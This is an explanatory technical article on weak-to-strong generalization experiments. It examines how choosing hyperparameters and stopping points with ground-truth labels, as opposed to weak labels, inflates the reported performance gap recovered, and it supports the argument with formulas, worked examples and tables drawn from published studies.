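# How much weak-to-strong gains shrink when hyperparameters are tuned without ground-truth labels

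## What weak-to-strong experiments measure and how their settings are chosen

In a weak-to-strong experiment, a capable model learns a task from the error-prone labels of a less capable one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) and found that the capable model usually ends up more accurate than its teacher. Other groups have since proposed methods to enlarge that gain. Each method has settings, such as the learning rate and when to stop training. Some researchers choose these settings by checking results against correct answers, which nobody would have in the situation the experiment represents. The gains they report may therefore be larger than anyone could get in practice.

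### Three models and what they stand for

Burns and colleagues split a dataset with known correct answers, the true labels, in half. They take a small language model already trained on a large body of text and finetune it, or train it further, on the first half. This model is the weak supervisor. Its predictions on the second half, including its errors, become the weak labels. A larger model, the strong student, then trains only on the weak labels. A fresh copy of the larger model, the strong ceiling, trains on the true labels instead, which gives an estimate of what the larger model can do with perfect supervision.

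The OpenAI team ran this experiment with models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language classification datasets, on chess puzzles, and on reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, repeated the language experiments with public models: Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters as supervisor and Llama 3 with 8 billion as student. It split the data into four portions. The supervisor trained on the first, which had true labels, and the student trained on the second, which had weak labels. The third, also with weak labels, was used to decide when to stop training the student, and the fourth, with true labels, was used for the final scores.

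Developers now steer chatbots largely through human ratings, which works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Burns and colleagues imagine a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code, too much for any reviewer to check reliably. They had no such model to experiment on, so they substituted a small, weak model for the human supervisor and a stronger model for the future one. They hope the strong model already represents the task internally, so that even flawed labels are enough to bring the ability out.

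They name two ways the substitution is imperfect. Future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, so they may copy human errors more readily than today's large models copy the errors of small ones. Today's models also learn from text that contains human-level answers to many of the test tasks, whereas superhuman answers may not appear in any training text. Either difference could make present results look better than later ones, even before tuning is considered.

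### Performance gap recovered

The usual summary of an experiment is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the ceiling 90% and the student 75%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that reproduced its supervisor's answers would score 0, and one that matched the ceiling would score 1.

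PGR divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling accuracy, so the same improvement in student accuracy raises PGR more when the gap is narrow. With the supervisor and ceiling held fixed, one more point of student accuracy raises PGR by about 0.033 if the gap is 30 points and by 0.10 if it is 10 points. Narrow gaps are common. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which pairs a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor with a 14-billion-parameter student, the gap is 9.6 points on SciQ (science questions), 11.0 on BoolQ (reading comprehension) and 10.6 on CosmosQA (commonsense reading).

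*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a sharper illustration on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The Llama 3 supervisor scores 74.8% and the ceiling is 80.36%, a gap of under 6 points. The DeepSeek supervisor scores 48.36% and the ceiling is 75.66%, a gap of 27 points. Compared with plain training on weak labels, the best version of the paper's method raises the Llama student's accuracy by 6.3 points and its PGR from 7% to 121%. It raises the DeepSeek student's accuracy by more, 10.6 points, but its PGR only from 51% to 90%. Judged by PGR alone, the method would seem to have helped Llama far more.

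Dividing by the gap also magnifies noise. On a 500-question subset of the MATH benchmark, one question changes accuracy by 0.2 points, or PGR by 2.4 points given the DeepSeek pair's 8.2-point gap. Shi and colleagues warn that such variation matters when the gap is small. When they rescored their models on a much larger MATH test set, one model's PGR fell from exactly 100% to 76%, partly because the supervisor's and ceiling's scores also changed. They still consider the 500 questions representative. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 corresponds to a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. PGR is meaningless when there is no gap to recover, so EleutherAI excluded from its comparisons four datasets on which supervisor, student and ceiling all scored nearly perfectly.

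PGR can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports students that did worse than their supervisors on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, which makes PGR negative. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models, the best student slightly exceeded its ceiling on average when training and test data came from the same source. The ceiling is also a trained model with its own settings, and tuning it badly inflates the PGR of every student measured against it. For that reason, when Burns and colleagues gave their reward-model students an extra round of training, they gave the ceiling the same round before computing PGR.

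Figures from different papers may not measure the same quantity even when they share a name. EleutherAI computes PGR from ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, uses excess risk, the error beyond what the best possible predictor would make. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a similar measure called "recovery", which sets zero at the student's score before any training, whereas PGR sets it at the supervisor's score. In one of the paper's experiments, the supervisor scores 43.1%, the untrained student 65.1%, the student trained on unfiltered weak labels 69.3%, and the model trained on true labels 73.8%. Recovery is then 48%, while PGR would be 85%.

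### Ways to choose a setting

A hyperparameter is a value that the researcher sets and that training does not learn, such as the learning rate, which scales each update to the model, or the number of passes over the data. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, so choosing when to stop means choosing a checkpoint. Researchers normally compare settings on a validation set, which is a set of examples kept out of training for this purpose, and compute the final score on a test set that they haven't used to make any choices. In ordinary machine learning, both sets have true labels. In weak-to-strong experiments, papers differ in whether the validation set has true labels or the weak model's labels.

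The rules in use fall into five groups:

- Selection on the test labels. The researcher scores several versions on the test set and reports the best. The headline results of Shi and colleagues are peaks of this sort, taken over a grid of thresholds for filtering out doubtful labels.
- Selection on a separate set of true labels. This keeps the test set clean, so the final score is an honest measure of the chosen model. The choice still depends on correct answers for the task.
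- Selection on held-out weak labels. The researcher keeps the version that agrees best with the supervisor on examples outside the training set, as EleutherAI does for the stopping point.
- A fixed default. The researcher decides in advance and leaves the setting alone. EleutherAI's three passes over the data and its learning rates work this way.
- Settings carried over from other tasks. For an additional run on SciQ, Shi and colleagues took their hyperparameters from OpenAI's published code. Uzunoğlu and colleagues go further and carry over a trained component: they fit a filter for weak labels on one benchmark with true labels, then apply it unchanged to benchmarks without them.

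Choosing settings by either of the first two rules is true-label tuning, and choosing them by agreement with held-out weak labels is weak-label tuning. Carried-over settings are harder to classify because they depend on true labels, but for tasks where those labels could plausibly be available. A "default" can also depend on true labels if its value came from earlier experiments scored against them.

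Weak-label tuning uses only information a real supervisor would have, but it gives a perfect validation score to a student that copies all the supervisor's mistakes and so has a PGR of 0. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related limit for a simplified case in which the student is a linear learner and the decision is which of several weak supervisors to trust. They construct two worlds with identical unlabelled data and identical supervisor predictions. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error one unit higher than that supervisor's in one world and three units lower in the other. Without some true labels, any procedure for telling whether the student improves on the supervisor must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. The theorems hold the student's hyperparameters fixed, so they do not directly cover the choice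 of learning rate or stopping point, but they make it doubtful that a cleverer use of weak labels alone could always replace true labels.

Shrinkage is a method's PGR on a task with true-label tuning minus its PGR on the same task with weak-label tuning or fixed defaults. Like PGR, it depends on the size of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 90%, a student that scores 75% when tuned on true labels and 72% when tuned on weak labels has a shrinkage of 0.1. If the gap were 10 points instead of 30, the same 3-point difference in accuracy would give a shrinkage of 0.3.

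### Where true labels enter

True labels can influence the reported model when a researcher uses them to pick a checkpoint, pick other settings, or decide which method to keep. Papers tend to be most explicit about the checkpoint. Burns and colleagues describe stopping at the best point according to true labels as cheating and not a valid method, and include it to show how much a better stopping rule might gain. Papers usually discuss the choice of other settings less. Shi and colleagues list all their filter thresholds and note that the best one varies significantly between tasks and datasets, so it is unclear how a user without true labels would find it.

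The choice of method is the easiest to overlook, because it happens before the final experiment and often isn't visible in the results. Burns and colleagues disclose in a footnote that they checked students against true labels many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they held back the largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks. In an appendix, they describe around ten other ideas they tried, most of which gave little or no improvement, and add that some might have done well with more careful tuning. The choice of method therefore depends partly on how well the researchers tuned each candidate. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes the same process at a larger scale. Nine parallel research agents running on Claude, the company's language model, searched for methods that raise PGR on a chat dataset, and Anthropic then tried the two highest-scoring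 methods on datasets the agents had not seen.

A study can avoid true labels for one of these choices and use them for another. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues used weak labels to choose the checkpoint but true labels to help decide which methods to keep.

Scoring the finished student on true labels is still acceptable. PGR can't be calculated without them, and Burns and colleagues allow them for this scientific purpose. The experimenter, unlike the overseer in the imagined situation, knows the answers, and measuring the student afterwards doesn't change it. Training the weak supervisor on true labels is acceptable too, since that training represents the human overseer's competence. Using true labels to select a model is different because it passes information into the reported model that the overseer wouldn't have. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also makes the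 result depend partly on luck. A practical check is whether the student could be trained, and every choice behind that training made, without access to the true labels for the student's task until one final model exists.

Whether true labels would be entirely missing in practice is debatable. Uzunoğlu and colleagues defend their filter by arguing that true labels are plentiful for well-studied benchmarks and scarce mainly for harder targets, so a supervisor could tune on easy problems and apply the result to difficult ones. Li and Cai calculate how few true labels would be enough to choose among supervisors in their linear setting. EleutherAI concludes that anyone relying on weak-to-strong training would need a "validation set" more reliable than ordinary human judgment just to confirm that the student had generalized as intended. If such a set existed, even a small one could also be used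 for tuning, and the relevant shrinkage would be the loss from having few true labels instead of none.

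## Why choosing settings on true labels raises the measured gain

A researcher who chooses settings on true labels will usually report a higher PGR than one who chooses them on weak labels, for two reasons. First, the student with the best score on weak labels may not be the one with the best score on true labels. When there is such a mismatch, the researcher who relied on weak labels ends up with a worse model. Second, any score on a limited set of questions includes some luck, and the highest of many scores usually includes a good deal of it, so reporting that score overstates how good the student is. Correcting this selection noise lowers the reported PGR but doesn't make the student any worse.

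### How agreement and accuracy come apart

Consider a task with two possible answers. Let w be the supervisor's accuracy, c1 the student's accuracy on questions the supervisor answers correctly, and c0 the student's accuracy on questions the supervisor gets wrong. The student's overall accuracy is

accuracy = w·c1 + (1 − w)·c0

Weak-label tuning replaces accuracy with agreement, the share of questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Where the supervisor is wrong, a student can only agree with it by being wrong too, so

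agreement = w·c1 + (1 − w)·(1 − c0)

A higher c1, the student's accuracy where the supervisor is right, raises the student's overall accuracy and its agreement with the supervisor equally. A higher c0, its accuracy where the supervisor is wrong, raises overall accuracy but lowers agreement, because the student disagrees with the supervisor whenever it corrects one of the supervisor's mistakes.

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the ceiling reaches 90%, and a researcher has to choose between two checkpoints:

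| Checkpoint | c1 | c0 | Accuracy | Agreement | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.575 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.776 | 0.896 | 0.38 |

Checkpoint B has learned the weak labels more thoroughly than A, including their errors, so it does slightly better than A where the supervisor is right and much worse where the supervisor is wrong. Weak-label tuning selects B by a margin of eight points, whereas true-label tuning selects A. Selecting B instead of A lowers PGR by 0.195, about a third of A's PGR. Weak-label tuning would still select B with an unlimited validation set, so the shrinkage is not due to chance.

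Moving from A to B, the change in c1 raises both scores by 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.021. The change in c0 lowers accuracy by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and raises agreement by the same amount. In general, the two scores rank a pair of students in opposite orders whenever the difference in (1 − w)·c0 is larger in absolute value than the difference in w·c1. When w is 0.7, this happens if the difference in c0 is more than 2.3 times the difference in c1. When the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the factor is 9. A better supervisor therefore leaves less room for the scores to conflict, but it may also leave a narrower gap to the ceiling, which makes any remaining loss larger when expressed as PGR.

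The same condition suggests which settings are risky to tune on weak labels. If the learning rate is so low that the student barely learns the task, the student does badly everywhere, and its agreement with the weak labels is also low. But a setting that mainly affects how closely the student copies its supervisor's mistakes changes c0, and copying more of those mistakes raises agreement while lowering accuracy. This is an inference from the formula, and experiments have tested it for only a few settings.

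Burns and colleagues measured agreement separately for questions the supervisor got right and questions it got wrong, using language tasks with two possible answers. Under plain finetuning, students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. Adding a confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions even against the weak labels, lowered agreement mainly on the questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. Agreement minus accuracy equals (1 − w)·(1 − 2·c0), where w is the supervisor's accuracy and c0 is the share of its mistakes that the student corrects, so those students must have corrected more than half of the mistakes. Weak-label tuning would have scored every one of those corrections as an error.

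The conflict is milder when there are more than two possible answers. A student can then be wrong in a different way from its supervisor, so agreement on the supervisor's mistakes may be lower than 1 − c0. The student's own scattered errors no longer count as agreement, but any supervisor errors it reproduces still do.

### Random mistakes and systematic mistakes

Weak labels would be a good guide if the supervisor's mistakes were random. In that case the student would be equally accurate on correctly and incorrectly labelled questions, so c1 and c0 would be the same, and the formula for agreement reduces to

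agreement = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)·accuracy

If the supervisor's errors are random and it is right more than half the time, the more accurate student also has the higher expected agreement with its labels. The errors still make differences between students harder to detect. When the supervisor is right 70% of the time (w = 0.7), a one-point difference in accuracy produces only a 0.4-point difference in expected agreement, so a researcher needs about six times as many weak labels as true labels to tell two students apart.

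Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove a more general result. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, that examples of each class get the correct label more often than any one wrong label, and that the model can represent a perfect classifier. A perfect classifier then has the highest possible accuracy on the noisy labels, and any classifier close to that maximum is close to perfect. They conclude that a noisy validation set is reliable for tuning hyperparameters and for early stopping.

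The theorem describes classifiers near the top and does not guarantee that two mediocre ones will be ranked correctly. In one synthetic experiment, Chen and colleagues mislabel 30% of one class and 20% of the other. With those rates and classes of equal size, a student that is right on 90% of the first class and 70% of the second has an accuracy of 80% and matches 64.0% of the noisy labels. A second student that is right on 70% of the first class and 88% of the second has an accuracy of 79% but matches 65.4%. Weak-label tuning would pick the second student, though its accuracy is only one point lower.

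A weak supervisor breaks the central assumption more seriously, because its mistakes depend on the question. Burns and colleagues call such errors "instance-dependent" and consider them much harder to deal with than uniform noise. A small model may fail on long questions or on those with a misleading keyword, and a student can learn that pattern. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) show that these errors can also mislead model selection. They trained two image classifiers on data in which 40% of the labels were wrong in an image-dependent way, and scored both on a validation set with the same noise rate. The first scored 46.5% and the second 45.9%, but on clean labels their accuracies were 65.8% and 69.9%. Anyone relying on the noisy scores would have deployed the worse model and lost 4.1 points of accuracy.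 The 0.6-point lead on noisy labels is small and might have gone the other way on a different sample, but the noisy scores did not reflect the much larger difference in true accuracy.

Collecting more weak labels doesn't solve this. The loss can be calculated in Li and Cai's pair of indistinguishable worlds. The best student learns from a mixture of two supervisors' labels, weighted 5/8 to 3/8 in one world and 3/8 to 5/8 in the other. A researcher who can't tell which world applies minimizes the worst-case loss by weighting the supervisors equally. The student's squared error is then 2.25 in either world, when 2 was achievable, and unlimited unlabelled data doesn't reduce that excess error of 0.25. Their example concerns mixing supervisors, not tuning, but the obstacle is similar because more labels from the same supervisor repeat its systematic errors.

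### How much luck the best score contains

Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher scores each one on 1,000 questions with true labels. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 points. If the errors in the scores were independent, the highest of the 20 scores would on average exceed the true accuracy by 1.87 standard errors, or about 2.4 points. With a gap of 15 points between supervisor and ceiling, the reported PGR would be 0.16 too high, even though the chosen checkpoint is no more accurate than the others.

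Real candidates answer the same test questions, which makes their scores correlated. If the sample happens to contain many easy questions, every score rises and the order hardly changes. Only questions that one candidate gets right and another gets wrong can decide between the two. Independent candidates with 80% accuracy would differ in this way on 32% of questions, whereas two checkpoints from one training run may differ on far fewer. If every pair differs on 8%, the typical chance difference between two scores is half as large, and so is the expected overstatement. The table uses a normal approximation and keeps the 1,000 questions, the 80% accuracy and the 15-point gap:

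| Equally good candidates | Overstatement if independent | In PGR | Overstatement if each pair differs on 8% of questions | In PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 points | 0.10 | 0.7 points | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.9 points | 0.13 | 1.0 points | 0.06 |
| 20 | 2.4 points | 0.16 | 1.2 points | 0.08 |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 0.19 | 1.4 points | 0.09 |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 0.21 | 1.6 points | 0.11 |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidate settings and halves when the test set is four times as large. The same is true of keeping the best-scoring random seed of an otherwise unchanged method.

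These figures illustrate the size of the effect but don't estimate it for any published experiment. Candidates in a real search differ in quality, and one that is clearly better than the rest would be chosen even without luck, so its score needs little correction. The effect is largest when many candidates are nearly tied. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their best test accuracies may be slightly too high because the evaluations are noisy.

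Rerunning a search on shuffled labels measures how much it finds by chance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for groups of inputs on which a language model's stated confidence is especially unreliable. A search over many groups is likely to turn up a bad one even if no real pattern exists, so for six combinations of model and dataset, they shuffled the training and validation labels and reran the entire search 20 times. With Qwen3-8B on a dataset of human preferences, the worst group's calibration error exceeded the overall error by 0.135 on the real labels and by an average of 0.063 on the shuffled ones. In three of the six combinations, the average excess on shuffled labels was zero to three decimal places. How much a search finds by chance therefore varies a lot between cases, which is a reason to measure it each time.

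A similar check for weak-to-strong experiments would be to train one configuration with 20 seeds, measure how far the best score is above the average, and then test the best-scoring model again on new questions. Any advantage that remains reflects a real difference between seeds, and the rest was luck on the original questions.

Tuning on weak labels is also subject to luck. A student may have a high agreement score by chance and be selected for it. That makes the choice worse but doesn't inflate the reported PGR, provided the final score comes from other questions with true labels. Chance high scores are common when the validation set is small. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022), a study of training with noisy labels, found a very low correlation between accuracy on small noisy validation sets and accuracy on clean test data. The study compared sets of several sizes,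 so a researcher who finds weak labels uninformative should first check whether there were enough of them.

### Scoring the winner on fresh questions

The usual remedy for selection noise is to choose settings on one set of true-labelled questions and report the score on another, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. In the example with 20 equal checkpoints, the reported accuracy would then average 80%, their true accuracy.

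Keeping the validation set separate from the test set does not address mismatch. With checkpoints A and B, a researcher with a separate true-labelled validation set still chooses A and correctly reports a PGR of 0.575, whereas an overseer with only weak labels would have chosen B and obtained 0.38. A clean test set is therefore not evidence that the reported gain is achievable without true labels.

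Three scores from the same set of trained students separate the two effects:

- the highest PGR that any student reaches on the test set;
- the test PGR of the student that scored best on a separate true-labelled validation set;
- the test PGR of the student that agreed best with held-out weak labels.

If these were 0.70, 0.58 and 0.38, the total shrinkage from the peak would be 0.32, with roughly 0.12 due to selection noise and 0.20 due to mismatch. The split is approximate because a limited validation set can also lead to a poor choice, and this is more likely with weak labels than with true ones.

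*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) comes close to this design. For each method, it reports three test accuracies, averaged over three seeds: the best at any epoch, the average over the last few epochs, and the accuracy at the epoch that scored highest on a noisy validation set. The gap between the first and the third combines mismatch with selection noise, because the best epoch is a peak on the test labels. A fourth score, from an epoch chosen on separate clean labels, would separate the two effects. The losses that Burns and colleagues measured for the stopping point also combine them, since they too picked the best step on test labels.

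### A fair comparison of the two rules

The simplest way to compare tuning rules is to train all the students before choosing among them. The researcher trains a student for every setting in the grid, repeats this with several seeds, and then applies each rule to the same finished students. This keeps the grid, the seeds and the search budget equal across rules. If an experiment already used true labels and the researcher kept the checkpoints, adding weak-label tuning requires only some extra scoring. Comparing rules under an adaptive search, in which each result determines what to try next, takes more compute because the search has to run separately for each rule, with the same number of trials.

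Both rules for choosing settings should use the same validation questions, with true labels for one and the supervisor's labels for the other. Otherwise, a difference in size or difficulty between the two sets could be mistaken for an effect of the labels. Neither the supervisor nor the student should have been trained on these questions.

The baseline needs as much tuning as the new method. Suppose a paper compares the best of 20 versions of a new method, scored on test labels, with a single run of plain finetuning. In the independent case in the table, selection noise alone would give the new method an apparent lead of 0.16 in PGR, and any real benefit of tuning would add to that lead. Trying 20 versions of each method removes most of that advantage, although a method whose results vary more from run to run still gains more from selection.

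The ceiling should stay the same for every selection rule, because changing it would distort the shrinkage. It should be tuned on true labels kept separate from the final test. In the earlier example, suppose the researcher used the 90% ceiling for checkpoint A but a badly tuned ceiling of 88% for checkpoint B. B's PGR would rise from 0.38 to 0.42 and the shrinkage would fall from 0.195 to 0.15, although neither student had changed.

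Fixed defaults can be included in the comparison as a third selection rule with only one candidate. The average score over the grid is also worth reporting, because it is the expected result of choosing a setting at random. If tuning on weak labels does no better than that average, the weak labels have provided no useful information about which setting to choose.

Another option is to use a small number of true labels. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) studies how to choose which examples to label when the candidate models already exist. Its method repeatedly selects the example whose label is expected to be most informative about which model is best. Across 18 collections of models, it identified the best one with up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest competing method. Okanovic and colleagues tuned the method's own setting, an assumed error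 rate, without true labels by treating the candidate models' pooled predictions as the answers. The resulting value was within 0.01 of the one that true labels would have given. This is encouraging for tuning on imperfect labels, but predictions pooled from many models may have fewer systematic errors than those of one weak supervisor.

The uncertainty in the shrinkage depends on how the two selected students differ from each other, so the researcher should compute a paired interval by comparing them question by question. Suppose exactly one of checkpoints A and B is correct on 12% of 1,000 test questions, and their accuracies differ by 3.9 points. A paired 95% interval for that difference runs from 1.8 to 6.0 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate samples would give a much wider interval, from 0.4 to 7.4. Dividing the paired interval by the 20-point gap between supervisor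 and ceiling gives a shrinkage between 0.09 and 0.30, if those two accuracies are treated as exact. To include their uncertainty, the researcher can resample the questions many times and recompute all four accuracies on each sample. Variation between seeds and tasks has to be estimated separately, because 1,000 questions from one dataset provide little information about other datasets.

### Spread, rank correlation and selection regret

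Three measurements over the same grid help explain why a rule failed or appeared to work, which average shrinkage alone can't do. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest true accuracy on the grid. If it is small, the setting hardly matters and no rule can lose much. The rank correlation compares the students' ranking by agreement to their ranking by true accuracy. It is 1 when the rankings match and −1 when they are reversed. Selection regret is the true accuracy of the best student minus that of the student the rule chose. Dividing regret by the gap between supervisor and ceiling puts it on the PGR scale. For checkpoints A and B, the spread is 0.039, the rank correlation is −1, and the regret of weak-label tuning is 0.039.

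Researchers tend to overestimate regret when they take the highest test score among the students as the best achievable accuracy. Among 20 equally good and independent students, the true regret of any choice is zero, but with a test of 1,000 questions this method gives an average measured regret of 2.4 points. Researchers can avoid this error by identifying the best student on one true-labelled set and scoring it on another.

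Rank correlation has a different weakness: a few bad settings can inflate it. If half the learning rates on a grid are so high that training fails, those students will rank last on both agreement and accuracy, and the correlation may be high even when ranking by agreement puts the best students in the wrong order. A researcher can check for this by recomputing the correlation on the better half of the students alone.

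Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use all three measurements in their work on confidence. They choose their method's two settings by how much the method improves the model's predictions on validation data. They built 25 artificial problems with known answers, which let them compare this choice with the best one on the grid. They measure success by the correlation between the estimated and true patterns of errors, so regret is the correlation lost relative to the best choice. The median regret was 0.008, but it reached 0.562 and 0.412 on two of the problems with the weakest signal. No problem with a stronger signal exceeded 0.044, a difference that an average over all the problems would have hidden.

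They attribute the large losses partly to flat grids, on which many settings perform about equally well. That can't be the full explanation, because a regret of 0.562 means that the settings differed by at least that much and the rule chose badly among them. Their low median also can't be carried over to weak-to-strong training. Their validation data contain actual outcomes, which are noisy but correct on average, so an unlimited supply would lead to the right setting, whereas unlimited weak labels would still favour the student that best reproduces its supervisor's mistakes.

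## How much the stopping point contributes

The stopping point seems to be the only setting for which anyone has measured the shrinkage directly. In OpenAI's original 2023 experiments on language tasks, choosing the stopping point with true labels gave a PGR about 10 percentage points higher than choosing it with weak labels, and about 15 points higher than training to the end.

### The measurement

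While a student trains on weak labels, its accuracy on true labels can rise, peak and then fall. Researchers can therefore report one of three checkpoints from the same run: the last one, the one with the highest accuracy on held-out weak labels, or the one with the highest accuracy on true test labels. Burns and colleagues compared the median PGR of all three across all their language tasks and supervisor-student pairs. For reward modelling, they compared only the last checkpoint and the best one. They also give separate language-task figures for pairs in which the supervisor and student differ greatly in size, with and without the confidence loss.

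| Task | Pairs of models | Training | True-label stopping compared with | Gain in PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | All | Plain | Last checkpoint | 15 points |
| Language | All | Plain | Weak-label stopping | 10 points |
| Language | Large gaps | Plain | Weak-label stopping | 15 points |
| Language | Large gaps | Confidence loss | Weak-label stopping | About 5 points |
| Reward modelling | All | Plain | Last checkpoint | About 5 points |

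Across all pairs, true-label stopping has an advantage of 15 over not stopping early and 10 over weak-label stopping. For large gaps, its advantage over weak-label stopping is 15.

Each gain in the table is also the amount lost when the stopping point is chosen without ground-truth labels. Where a gain is measured against the last checkpoint, it is the loss from training for a fixed default length, which is two passes over the data for language tasks and one for reward modelling. The chess students trained for five passes without early stopping, and Burns and colleagues don't report a corresponding figure for them.

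The main language results in the paper already use weak-label stopping. These include the findings that a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovers about half the gap, and that the confidence loss raises this to nearly 80%. Subtracting 10 points from either figure would be a mistake, because true labels would have added those points. The main reward-modelling and chess results don't depend on true-label stopping either, because those students trained to the end.

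Ten points of PGR is a large difference relative to the gain itself, since it would raise a student from 0.5 under weak-label stopping to 0.6, an increase of a fifth. Five points is also large for reward modelling, where plain finetuning usually recovers only about 10% of the gap.

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison, so the evidence is limited to one family of OpenAI models. EleutherAI used weak labels to decide when to stop training public models. Repeating the comparison on such models would mostly require saving the checkpoints and also scoring them on true labels.

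### How much of the gain weak labels secure

Across all language tasks and model pairs, the best possible stopping rule would gain 15 points over the last checkpoint and 10 points over weak-label stopping. This implies that weak-label stopping gains about 5 points over the last checkpoint, a third of the possible gain.

That fraction is approximate because it comes from subtracting medians, and the difference between two medians can be far from the typical difference. Suppose three students have PGRs of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.60 at the last checkpoint and 0.50, 0.42 and 0.62 at their best checkpoints. The median rises from 0.40 to 0.50, but two of the three students gain only 0.02. Rounding adds more uncertainty. If Burns and colleagues rounded both gains to the nearest five points, weak-label stopping could have achieved anywhere from none of the available gain to a little over half.

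Selection noise may slightly inflate the best accuracies, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't inflate the scores of the other two checkpoints, which were chosen without test scores. Any inflation therefore raises the 15 and the 10 equally and leaves the 5-point difference unchanged. If the peaks were 2 points of PGR too high, the true gains would be 13 and 8, and weak-label stopping would have secured 38% of the available gain instead of 33%.

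Weak-label stopping may recover only part of the gain because held-out weak labels can reveal only one of the two ways a student can get worse. A student may memorize individual training examples, including mistakes that follow no pattern. It then becomes less accurate on new questions and agrees with the supervisor less often, so the held-out labels can reveal the problem. Or it may learn a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes, which lowers its accuracy on new questions but raises its agreement with the supervisor, so weak-label stopping lets training continue past the peak in accuracy. The language students went through their data twice and may have done both, but Burns and colleagues did not measure the two effects separately.

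The second problem was probably the main one for their reward models. With large gaps, accuracy often began to fall well before the end of the first pass, when the student had seen no example more than once. Burns and colleagues note that a student can learn its supervisor's errors without overfitting to specific examples. If that caused the decline, weak-label stopping would have recovered little of the 5 points available for reward modelling, though they did not report that comparison.

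### Large gaps and the confidence loss

When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the confidence loss reduced the advantage of choosing the stopping point with true labels rather than weak labels from 15 points to about 5. Students trained with this loss copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes late in training, so the choice of checkpoint mattered less.

The stopping rule can therefore change how much better one method looks than another. With the smallest supervisor, the largest student and weak-label stopping, the confidence loss raises median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, a lead of roughly 55 points over plain finetuning. If true-label stopping added 15 points to plain finetuning and 5 to the confidence loss, the lead would fall to about 45. This calculation is rough because it applies figures for large gaps in general to a single pair of models, but it shows that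 stopping both methods on true labels can understate how much the confidence loss helps someone who has only weak labels.

The comparison covers only the stopping point. The confidence loss also has its own settings, which may affect results a lot even when the stopping point matters little.

### The combined result for reward modelling

The paper's highest reward-modelling result depends on true-label stopping. Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies in the preference data, without showing it which replies people preferred. This step, called generative finetuning, raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. Adding true-label stopping brought PGR to about 30 to 40%, which they describe as competitive with their results on language tasks and chess.

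An overseer without true labels could do the generative finetuning but couldn't choose the same checkpoint. Adding 10 to 20 points to the roughly 10% from plain finetuning gives an estimated PGR of 20 to 30% without early stopping. About 10 points of the combined result would then depend on true labels. These estimates come from adding rounded ranges, so the real contribution could be noticeably smaller or larger. Burns and colleagues don't report results for generative finetuning with weak-label stopping, so it's unclear how much of that contribution an overseer could keep.

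The generative step may also be a source of leakage, because the student may have learned from text better than anything its supervisor could write. The step ignores the preference labels and includes the replies that people ranked worst, but some replies may have come from humans or from models stronger than the student.

In a summary on OpenAI's website, Burns and colleagues say that the confidence loss doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data, but that other approaches, including "optimal early stopping", show "signs of life". In their experiments, they needed true labels to find the optimal stopping point.

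### Why students improve first and copy mistakes later

With unlimited data, a student trained only to match the weak labels should eventually reproduce them perfectly, giving a PGR of 0. Any gain therefore depends on stopping training before the student fully imitates its supervisor, or on having too little data for it to learn to do so.

EleutherAI compares pretraining to a Bayesian prior to explain why a student might learn the task itself first. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rough rules than for the correct answers, because those rules generated them. But the pretrained student starts out favouring the correct answers because it already represents the task well. A small amount of training can bring out that knowledge, but with more training the evidence for the supervisor's rules can outweigh that prior.

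This fits what Burns and colleagues observed in reward modelling. Accuracy usually rose throughout training when supervisor and student were close in size, but often rose and then fell when the gap was larger. They also found that, even without early stopping, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. These findings are compatible because a large student may finish training with fewer copied mistakes than a small one, but more than it had when its accuracy peaked.

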